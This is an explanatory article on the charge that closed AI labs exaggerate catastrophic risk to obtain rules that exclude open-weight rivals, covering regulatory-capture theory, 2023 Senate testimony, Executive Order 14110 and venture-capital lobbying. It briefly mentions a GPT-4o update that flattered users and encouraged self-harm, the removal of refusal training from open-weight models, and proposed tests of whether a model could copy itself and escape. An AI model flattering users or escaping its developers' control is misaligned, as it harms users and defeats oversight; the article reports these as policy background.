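# The claim that AI risk warnings protect large firms from open-source competition

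## What the charge says and what would show it to be true

Since 2023 a number of computer scientists and investors have accused large AI companies of exaggerating catastrophic risks from AI to obtain rules that keep out competitors, especially those that give their models away for anyone to run. The machine-learning researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are the best-known proponents of this charge. Public records can settle some parts of it, such as what a company asked a legislature to do, but other parts, such as why the company asked, are much harder to establish. People often treat evidence for one part as evidence for another.

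AI risk warnings refer to different kinds of catastrophe. In philosophy, "existential risk" covers human extinction and other permanent losses, such as a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. In the AI debate, it usually means extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. "Catastrophic risk" also includes lesser mass harms, such as an epidemic that someone starts with an engineered pathogen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides using the two terms interchangeably. The paper also distinguishes disasters that people cause by misusing an AI system or having an accident with it from disasters in which the system itself pursues goals that conflict with human interests.

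### Open-weight and closed models

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, set during training on huge amounts of data. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed survey of the scientific evidence. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

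The maker of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, which leaves the maker able to watch for abuse, cut off a customer, change the model overnight or withdraw it. The "closed labs" are the companies whose leading models work this way, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. (OpenAI has also published the weights of some other models.)

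An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but strictly, the term also requires openness about the code and data behind the model, and a licence that lets users do what they like with it. Meta's Llama 2 did not meet the licence requirement. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) notes that Meta restricted its use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

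A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Sites that host models can take one down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

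Safeguards are also easier to strip from an open-weight model. Users can switch off the separate software that screens requests, and further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful ones. Clever prompts can get past a closed model's safeguards too, so this difference is one of degree. The difference in recall is absolute, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights it has released.

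Open-weight models are also hard for closed labs to compete with, because a closed lab charges for access, while a customer who downloads a good enough model needs only computers to run it. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a closed lab's model, a technique called distillation. Stanford researchers did this in 2023 when they trained Alpaca, a small version of a Meta model, on answers from ChatGPT. Later research found that such imitations matched the original on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth.

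### Moats and regulatory capture

In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors from taking a firm's customers. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because open-source developers were catching up so fast. Vipra and Korinek (2023) disagreed in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They found high barriers to competing with the most capable models, chiefly the cost of computing power, data and skilled staff, but much stronger competition among less capable ones. Whichever view is right, a company might also want a legal barrier, and the charge is that the closed labs sought one.

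The classic theory of how firms get such barriers comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political power would seek control over entry rather than cash, because new firms would enter to share a cash subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

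Stigler's study of truck regulation is closer to the AI case, because the rules had a respectable public purpose. Heavy trucks damage roads, and by the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. But Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Road wear can't explain the difference, because it doesn't depend on how many stations a truck serves.

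Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though it became the standard reference for the idea. His theory fits the charge imperfectly. An article in ProMarket (2021) points out that the theory has trouble explaining why regulation begins, since industries have so often fought new rules. This problem applies to AI because its rules are new. Stigler also did not think that the biggest firms always win. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners got quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent.

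Later scholars widened the concept. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. This covers both strict rules that block newcomers and what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or scrapped. They think most recent complaints about capture concern the corrosive kind. They add that capture comes in degrees, and that the public can still be better off with a rule that industry has skewed in its favour than without it.

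*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with policy experts, observes that most commentators on AI who speak of capture mean Stigler's older version, in which incumbents back stringent rules such as licensing. The charge is a claim of this kind. A company that lobbies to gut a safety bill may also be capturing regulation, but that is nearly the opposite of what the charge describes.

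Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately pursued this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Evidence that a firm had a motive, or that it gained, is not enough. Their cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to end federal railway regulation, because the regulator would come to see things the railways' way. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

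### Two ways a safety rule can exclude a rival

The simpler way is through fixed costs, which stay roughly the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run safety tests, pay an outside auditor and file reports, at an invented cost of $2 million a year. That is 20 percent of revenue for a firm with $10 million in revenue and 0.01 percent for one with $20 billion. If each firm kept 15 cents of every dollar as profit before the law, the small one goes from a profit of $1.5 million to a loss of $500,000, while the large one's profit falls from $3 billion to $2.998 billion. At that margin, any firm with less than about $13.3 million in revenue would now lose money. Vipra and Korinek make the general point about OpenAI's early suggestions for regulation, writing that large companies can comply more easily "no matter what the intentions are".

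How much this matters depends on how the law is drafted. A law can exempt firms below a certain revenue, or apply only to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26 (a compute threshold). In either case, the small firm in the example may be exempt. The mechanism is also weak against a rival building frontier models. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost more than $100 million, and $2 million is less than 2 percent of that. Fixed costs therefore mainly threaten small companies that the law still covers.

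The other way to exclude a rival is to impose a duty that it cannot meet, however much it spends. A law might instead require developers to monitor how people use their models and to withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Closed labs already do both, but an open-weight developer can do neither once it has released the weights. Bommasani and colleagues describe such rules as appearing neutral but imposing "asymmetric compliance burdens". Their main example is liability for whatever people produce with a model or its modified descendants, since an open developer has no control over the modifications. A companion article, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, describes such liability, together with a duty to label AI-generated content, as a de facto ban on open models.

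*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that many existing safety protocols assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. It proposes substitutes that need no control after release, including stricter triggers in pre-release tests, rather than concluding that open developers should have no duties. Legislators therefore have some choice in how to make open-weight models safer. An open-weight developer could comply with a duty to withdraw "every copy under the developer's control", but not with a duty to withdraw every copy.

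The two mechanisms affect different firms. A duty that open-model developers cannot meet would have hurt Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, when it published Llama 2, but would spare a ten-person start-up with a closed model. A fixed cost would hurt the start-up and spare Meta. People who make the charge tend to speak of "open source" and "little tech" together, but a given rule may well hurt only one of them.

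### The five claims

Taken apart, the charge contains five claims that someone could check:

- Asking: the closed labs sought rules of this kind.
- Effect: the rules fall hardest on open developers and small firms.
- Motive: market protection is why the companies voice the fear.
- Risk: the danger is exaggerated.
- Outcome: a few companies end up controlling AI.

Testimony, lobbying records, and letters for or against particular bills are the best evidence of what firms have asked for. A general call for "regulation" is weak evidence, since it commits nobody to anything. A closed lab pressing for a licence requirement, or for a duty that open developers cannot meet, would support the claim. A record of closed labs opposing such rules, weakening them, or proposing exemptions for small and open developers would count against it. Public statements need checking against private lobbying, because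 a company can praise regulation in public and lobby against it in private.

To judge a rule's effect, one can check whom it covers, at what threshold, with which exemptions, and whether complying requires control over the model. Evidence of behaviour is stronger, such as developers cancelling or delaying an open release because of the rule. The claim fails for a rule that in practice binds only the largest closed labs. A heavier burden on open developers is also not necessarily unfair, because it may match a difference in marginal risk, the extra risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

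Motive is the hardest of the five to test. Internal documents that discuss safety rules as a way to hold off rivals would be strong evidence. So would a pattern in which a company supports safety measures that burden open competitors and resists those that burden only itself. Evidence against the charge would include warnings that people at a company gave before they had any market to protect, or support for rules that cost the company more than its rivals. The warnings are also unusual. Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the dangers of their products. The usual precedents are therefore poor support for the charge, though they don't refute it, since a seller who expects rules to hurt rivals more than itself has a reason to behave differently.

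The evidence on whether the risks are exaggerated consists of tests of what models can do, records of actual harm, and arguments about how more capable systems would behave. None of it concerns companies. The claim that the risks are exaggerated gains support if models give a would-be attacker little beyond what a search engine provides, and loses it if they give real help with weapons or escape their developers' control. Experts disagree so widely that, as Swoboda and colleagues remark, at least one set of leading figures must be fundamentally wrong. Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely than closed release does. If they are right, a warning about machines escaping human control supports regulating all frontier developers, and the case against open weights in particular has to rest mostly on misuse.

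The last part of the charge concerns the outcome, and the evidence is market shares, prices, the number of firms near the frontier, and how good and widely used open models are. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to concentrate even without regulation, because training costs so much, so a market with only three firms would not show that safety rules were the cause. Having many strong open models on the market would count quite directly against the claim, at least while that lasted.

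### Why motive does not settle truth

Proving one of the five claims never proves another, but the claims are connected. If no closed lab ever asked for exclusionary rules, the claim about motive loses most of its interest. If the rules exclude nobody, they cannot be the reason a few companies end up controlling AI.

A warning can be both self-serving and true. The truck limits are an ordinary example. Stigler found that states set stricter limits where trucks competed more closely with the railways and where the roads were worse. The railways had a selfish interest in the limits, and heavy trucks did break up bad roads. Similarly, if an AI executive gloated in an internal memo about the competitive value of a safety law, the memo would be good evidence of the executive's motives but no evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

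A sincere warning can also produce a rule that protects incumbents. An official who fears misuse and has only dealt with closed models may write "the developer shall monitor use" without realising that this outlaws open release. The rule then has the effect the charge describes, though nobody wanted it. A company can also lobby cynically for a barrier, only for the legislature to pass something harmless.

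Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a rule is captured only if it departs from the public interest. Whether a burden on open-weight models does so also depends largely on how dangerous those models are. Someone who thinks the danger is real can look at the same statute and lobbying record as LeCun and see a company asking for a sensible law that also happens to benefit it. Evidence about lobbying alone will not settle that disagreement.

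Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture made by companies or investors that seemed to stand to gain. An investor with money in open-source start-ups profits from lighter rules, much as a closed lab may profit from heavier ones. That interest is a reason to check the investor's claims against the text of the bills, but it isn't evidence against the charge.

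## The 2023 proposal to license powerful AI models

The claim took shape in spring and summer 2023, after the heads of two closed labs asked the US Senate to regulate the most powerful AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that developers of these models should need a government licence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory safety tests before release, and warned that open-weight models were on a dangerous path. In a memo leaked twelve days before Altman testified, a Google engineer had told colleagues that open-source developers were overtaking them. The timing made it easy to suspect a connection between this competition and the calls for regulation. Three weeks after Altman's testimony, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay accusing AI executives of seeking regulation for profit.

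### The Google memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, circulated the memo inside Google in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau was reacting to what followed Meta's February launch of LLaMA, a language model whose weights leaked about a week later. Within weeks, outsiders were running it on a laptop and training improved versions for a few hundred dollars or less. One of these, Berkeley's Koala, cost $100 to train. When people compared it with ChatGPT, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

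Much of the saving came from low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of corrections to them. Other people can then reuse these corrections and add to them. Sernau thought that experiments which had once taken the output of a major research organisation now took one person an evening with a good laptop. He complained that open developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

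Sernau also concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one of similar quality came without restrictions. People who make the charge can use this to show that someone inside a closed lab saw open models as a threat to its business. But he advised Google to join the open developers by publishing the weights of some small models and becoming the platform on which others built, as it had with Android and Chrome. He did not mention regulation, and he called tight control over models "a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could use a model that was already free.

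The memo was also one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it. Like Olney's railway letter, it is evidence of what one well-placed person thought, and its author worked at a different company from the one that later proposed a licence. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had already been calling for licensing.

### Altman's licence

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his opening statement, printed in *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman gave a three-part plan. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could revoke the licence. The agency would also set tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether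 it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, outside experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to train a model, and that the agency could raise or lower this threshold as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, though he admitted it would be harder to write. His two examples were the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He gave no figure for either kind of threshold.

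Altman made a point of exempting small developers. For less capable models, he told Ossoff, "we don't wanna stop our open source community", individual researchers or new start-ups. When Senator Peter Welch later asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman said it could slow American industry so much that China overtook it, or impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But he thought small developers would still have to comply with some rules, and that a smaller model could still do great harm. He did not want the licence to apply to the models of 2023, and told Senator Mazie Hirono that it was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches human abilities in every area.

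The proposal asks for control over entry to the market, which is the kind of favour Stigler expected an industry to want, though it stops well short of asking to outlaw open-source AI. The tests and audits need not exclude anyone, because an open-weight developer can submit a model for testing before it publishes the weights. But if that developer later lost its licence, it could not withdraw the copies already in circulation. An agency that took its power of revocation seriously would probably have hesitated to license a powerful open-weight release at all.

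The exemption also depended on open models remaining weaker than the leading closed ones. Once an open model crossed the threshold, its developer would need a licence. Altman's preference for a capability test made this more likely, because such a test could cover a small, cheap model with dangerous abilities that a computing threshold would exempt. There is a safety case for that choice, since a model that can help design a deadly pathogen is dangerous even if it was cheap to train, but it would have given small developers less protection.

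Altman told Senator Cory Booker that he expected few companies at the frontier because of the cost of training. When Booker asked if that was dangerous, Altman replied that it had both benefits and dangers, and that one benefit was having fewer developers to watch closely. A sceptic can reasonably find this opinion convenient for the head of OpenAI.

The worry about capture came up in the hearing itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, warned of rules so burdensome that "we just keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus still wanted an agency, with safety reviews modelled on those for new drugs. He was sitting next to Altman, and told the senators that Altman's fears were obviously sincere. Senator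 Lindsey Graham supported licences at least as strongly as Altman did, and compared AI to nuclear power plants.

IBM, the large established company on the panel, was more reluctant than the others to support licensing. Its witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she didn't think so, and on licences she said only "some of them potentially, yes". If big technology firms in general wanted licensing, IBM should have been in favour. The charge therefore has to be about the companies building the most advanced large models, a much smaller group than "big tech".

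### Amodei on released weights

Ten weeks later, on 25 July, Amodei testified before the same subcommittee (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). He said that Anthropic, working with biosecurity experts, had found that existing AI tools could fill in some of the steps needed for a biological attack, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

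He proposed that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests "before they can be released to the public at all", with outside parties and government security experts doing some of the testing. He did not ask for a licence by name and had no preference between a new agency and the existing ones. The other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, explicitly supported licensing.

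Near the end of the hearing, the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked the witnesses about open-source releases. He said people had modified the image model Stable Diffusion to produce sexual images without the subject's consent. He and Hawley had also written to Meta about LLaMA.

Amodei said that open source was good for most sciences and that small and medium-sized AI models were not seriously dangerous. He thought even the largest open models released so far carried relatively limited risks, so "construed very narrowly, I'm not sure I have an objection". He was worried about the next few years, and thought open models were on "a very dangerous path" if they kept growing. He told the senators that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. He allowed that there might be ways to release weights with safeguards that were harder to remove, and wanted the Senate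 to challenge advocates of open release to find them. He also objected to the term "open source" for models that cost large companies tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and thought such companies should have somewhat different obligations from small developers.

In November 2026, LeCun reposted a clip from this hearing as proof that Amodei wanted to outlaw open models, according to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report's quotation begins after the concessions, as does the one in a 2023 press release from Senator Blumenthal's office. With the concessions included, the testimony is a forecast about future models and an accurate description of what a developer gives up by releasing weights. The forecast has to be judged against the evidence on risk.

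Amodei wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). His 2023 testimony is consistent with that, since he never proposed one. But his proposals were not neutral. A compulsory test before release would stop the publication of any open model that failed. Amodei also agreed with Blumenthal that there should be a way to recall or modify a model if the tests turned out to have been wrong. This was sensible, given how poor he thought the tests were, but an open-weight developer cannot meet such a requirement.

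The most restrictive suggestion that afternoon came from Bengio, a university professor. He had earlier worried that people could cheaply retrain public models to produce disinformation. He said that one immediate fix was to stop releasing more large pretrained models, and that governments could act on this because so few companies were able to make them. Amodei later said that he strongly shared Bengio's view of open source, then added qualifications. Bengio therefore took a harder line than Amodei, a chief executive with a closed model to sell, although he had none himself. This doesn't reveal Amodei's motives, but it shows that someone could favor restricting open releases without having a market to protect.

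The charge that closed labs sought rules that would hinder open competitors is partly right. Altman, the head of one closed lab, asked for licensing of the most capable models. The head of another asked for tests and a recall mechanism that would have burdened powerful open releases most. Neither asked for rules against the open models that existed in 2023, and Altman asked Congress to spare small developers.

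### From a licence to a reporting rule

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley took up the idea of licensing in a framework for legislation. They proposed that an independent body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, and gave GPT-4 as an example. This went further than Altman, who had said that the models available at the time did not need a licence. Congress never enacted the framework.

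President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require information from companies that were developing powerful AI models or planning to. Until the Commerce Department settled on a better definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies with models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans and how they were securing the work, who owned and possessed the models' weights and how they protected them, and the results of their safety tests.

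The order did not require companies to get a licence or government approval, or to pass the tests they reported. It also did not prohibit publishing weights. The question about protecting weights was an odd one for open-weight developers, but they could truthfully answer that anyone could download theirs.

The threshold was also far above the computation used to train the open models of the time. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in its training data. For Llama 2, that is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10^23. The table applies the same rule to the largest well-known open-weight models released shortly before the order and while it was in force.

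| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 119 times |
| Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi) | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 26 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 times |

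None of these models reached the threshold. GPT-4 probably did not either, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The start-ups and hobbyists in Sernau's memo, with their $100 training runs, were far below it. Any developer that later reached the threshold would be spending so much on training that the cost of filing reports would hardly matter.

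The table also shows how quickly the margin was shrinking. The largest open model of July 2024 used ten times as much computing as the largest of September 2023, and another tenfold increase would have taken Meta well past 10^26, the level at which the order required reports. If Congress had set a licensing threshold at GPT-4's estimated computing level, in line with the senators' example, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed a licence in 2024, little more than a year after Altman assured the Senate that he wanted to protect open source. This was a good argument against the licence, whether or not Altman was sincere.

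The order left the question of open weights to the Commerce Department, which had 270 days to consult the public and report. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024. The agency assessed marginal risk and concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act if a model crossed them. The NTIA counted a wider range of developers and less concentrated control of the market among the benefits of open weights. The administration was therefore advising against the restriction that critics feared at that time, fourteen months after Altman's testimony, although it had taken the warnings seriously enough to issue the order.

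In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump ended the reporting duty on 20 January 2025 by revoking the order, which had been in force for less than fifteen months. The duty did not stop or delay any publicly known open-weight language model, and by the estimates above it did not require a report on even the largest ones. The federal episode is therefore weak evidence that safety rules fall hardest on open developers. The licence might have had that effect, depending on its threshold and on how the agency handled revocation, but nobody had to comply with it.

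Altman returned to Congress in May 2025, for the first time since his licensing proposal, according to Fortune (2025). He stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down. He and three other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift for some of them. OpenAI later opposed state rules as well. If the licence was meant to shut out competitors, OpenAI had stopped pressing for it in public within two years, without getting it. The change also makes it harder to believe that Altman's 2023 proposal reflected a settled view about safety, because the models had become considerably more capable by 2025.

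## What venture investors said

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and profit when a few of them grow large or sell for a high price, so they have an interest in whether newcomers can enter a market. The venture investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he argued that AI executives were exploiting other people's sincere fears to obtain a cartel. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has lobbied on that basis ever since, although two of its staff wrote in 2026 that the rules it feared had failed to pass.

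### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when legal sellers were closed. Andreessen applied the analogy to the national Prohibition of the 1920s and then to AI.

Andreessen argued that new technologies set off moral panics, which may inflate a legitimate concern. Some people then demand restrictions because they honestly expect a disaster. He called them Baptists, and counted most people who warn of human extinction among them. Others, the bootleggers, want the same restrictions because they would profit. In AI, he wrote, these are chief executives who would make more money behind regulatory barriers that protected "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors"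 from start-ups and open source. The Baptists supply the public cause, but he thought the bootleggers get the law they want, even when the Baptists are right, because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical.

That concession makes his argument more careful than the claim that AI warnings are a sales trick, but it also means the argument isn't enough to show that AI should go unregulated. If the danger is real, the obvious response is to keep the bootleggers away from the drafting and exempt small firms where possible. Andreessen accepted that impugning motives wasn't enough, and argued that the fear of extinction is a category error. He wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and has no more goals of its own than a toaster. This is a weak reply, because a program doesn't have to be alive to pursue an objective that its developers specified badly. He also complained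 that the believers had no testable hypothesis, but three weeks earlier Altman had suggested to the Senate that regulators test whether a model could copy itself and escape.

Andreessen fully accepted one danger, that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. Such misuse is also the main argument against open weights. He answered that such crimes were already illegal, that governments should use AI to prevent them, and that suppressing AI would take a world government watching every computer. The last point is a much stronger argument against a general ban than against a licence for the few developers who could afford to train a model like GPT-4.

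Andreessen called the big AI companies "jewels of modern capitalism" and wanted them to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". He objected only to governments shielding them from competition because of claims about risk that he thought mistaken. He argued that start-ups should have the same freedom to build, with no government assistance, and that open source should face no regulatory barriers. He also wanted governments to work with companies on defences against misuse, and America and its allies to try to beat China.

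Andreessen's essay names no executive and cites no internal document, so readers cannot use it to check his claim about the executives' motives. A month later, he said on his firm's podcast that big companies wanted a regulatory barrier that only firms with "fleets of lawyers" could cross. A spokesperson declined to give examples of the companies he meant (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). Altman's call for licensing was on the public record by then, but it does not establish his motive.

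Andreessen also stretched the word "bootlegger" to cover researchers whose salaries or grants depend on alarm about AI, although a salary doesn't protect anyone from competitors. In this broader sense, a bootlegger is anyone with money at stake, a description that would apply equally well to venture investors.

### Prohibition, banks and city Wi-Fi

Andreessen relied on the history of Prohibition to argue that the bootleggers win. Bootleggers did profit from it, and Confino notes that historians of the Mob generally date modern organised crime in America to Prohibition. But the law enriched outlaws while ruining the established industry of legal brewers, distillers and saloons. Prohibition would closely parallel the AI charge only if the big breweries had campaigned for it and obtained an exemption for themselves. The example shows that people can profit from a moral law without sharing the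 morals behind it, but not that incumbents gain a barrier against new entrants.

His other example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. He wrote that reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but that the big banks had co-opted the law and were now much larger. Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, repeated the example two years later in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025). He added that more than a thousand community banks had closed since the law passed, because only large institutions could afford the lawyers.

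Big banks did grow and small ones did disappear, but it is hard to say how much of this Dodd-Frank caused. The number of insured American banks and thrifts had already fallen from about 18,000 in 1984 to under 8,000 by 2010. Some of the largest banks also grew by buying troubled rivals in 2008, when JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual and Wells Fargo took over Wachovia. Dodd-Frank put its strictest supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but small banks still had to comply with many other rules, and the fixed costs may well have sped up the closures. The analogy also requires that big banks shaped the law to their advantage, and figures on bank size can't show whether they did.

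Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, gave a better example in a talk in Los Angeles in September 2023, after getting the audience to shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent. Benchmark had invested in Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment let cities offer free Wi-Fi downtown. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) recounts his claim that hundreds of mayors were interested until Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature, and that similar rules then spread to other states. A sceptic could check this story because it involves named companies, identifiable bills and a rival product that the bills hurt, though Gurley was an investor in the losing company.

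Gurley then turned to AI, showing a newspaper headline about Altman's Senate testimony. He said incumbents were spreading "a negative open-source message", and that he thought they did so because open source was their biggest threat. His description of the message fits Amodei's testimony better than Altman's, and the motive was his guess.

Better evidence on motive came from inside OpenAI. Mollman quotes a March 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained why the company had stopped publishing its work. Sutskever said it would be unwise to open-source AI once it became extremely powerful, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. He was admitting that OpenAI kept its models closed mainly for commercial reasons. However, a company can guard its own secrets without wanting the law to restrict others.

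Gurley ended by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. Steve Blank objected in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (2023) that this was bad advice for start-ups entering regulated markets. Andreessen Horowitz evidently agreed with Blank, since it soon became one of the most active technology investors in Washington.

### Andreessen Horowitz in Washington

Soon after President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter of protest, Press Herald reported. Its signers included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator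 Y Combinator, warned against rules "only the largest firms can satisfy".

Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, went further in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), calling parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open source. Little in the order supports this, since its reporting requirement applied to no known open-weight language model.

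The complaint about what large companies were asking for was better supported. Like Altman, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had supported licensing AI. When Press Herald approached Microsoft, a spokesperson pointed to testimony in which Smith had backed licensing by an independent government body.

In December 2023 Casado made the argument at a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) listed "AI doomerism" among the greatest risks of the AI era because it could lead to misguided rules. He predicted that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit a licensing regime to sideline start-ups. Much of the statement argued against a ban on open-source AI, though neither Altman nor Amodei had requested one.

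Casado complained that people who predicted catastrophe offered little or no data. In his own statement, he wrongly claimed that recent advances had "solved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can explain. Researchers could explain only fragments of what happens inside a large model, and their methods remain incomplete today. The error is irrelevant to whether large companies wanted protection, but legislators were hearing the claim as a reason to think open models didn't need regulation.

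The firm broadened its programme in July 2024. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote that incumbents could "wire the government" against start-ups, which they called Little Tech. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party, and the firm later put money into election campaigns. Besides their complaints about AI, they objected to the treatment of cryptocurrency companies, a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, and regulators who stopped big companies from buying start-ups.

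The last of these is hard to reconcile with the rest. Blocking large companies from buying their challengers should help prevent a few of them from controlling a market. But selling start-ups to large companies is one of the main ways venture investors make money, and Andreessen and Horowitz sided with venture capital over competition. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* made the harsher accusation that the firm was fighting consumer protection to defend its portfolio.

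Although the two founders had distinguished Little Tech from Big Tech, in November 2024 they published a joint policy paper, *AI for Startups*, with Smith and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. They asked governments to protect open source, regulate the misuse of AI, and impose rules only where the benefits exceeded the costs (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). A year earlier, Microsoft had been pointing reporters to its support for licensing. The joint paper is evidence against a lasting campaign for licensing, at least by Microsoft.

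In its advice to the Trump administration on a national AI plan, a16z wrote that all recent cutting-edge AI products had come from start-ups. This is plausible only if OpenAI and Anthropic count as start-ups, but people who claim that AI risk warnings protect incumbents usually mean those two companies.

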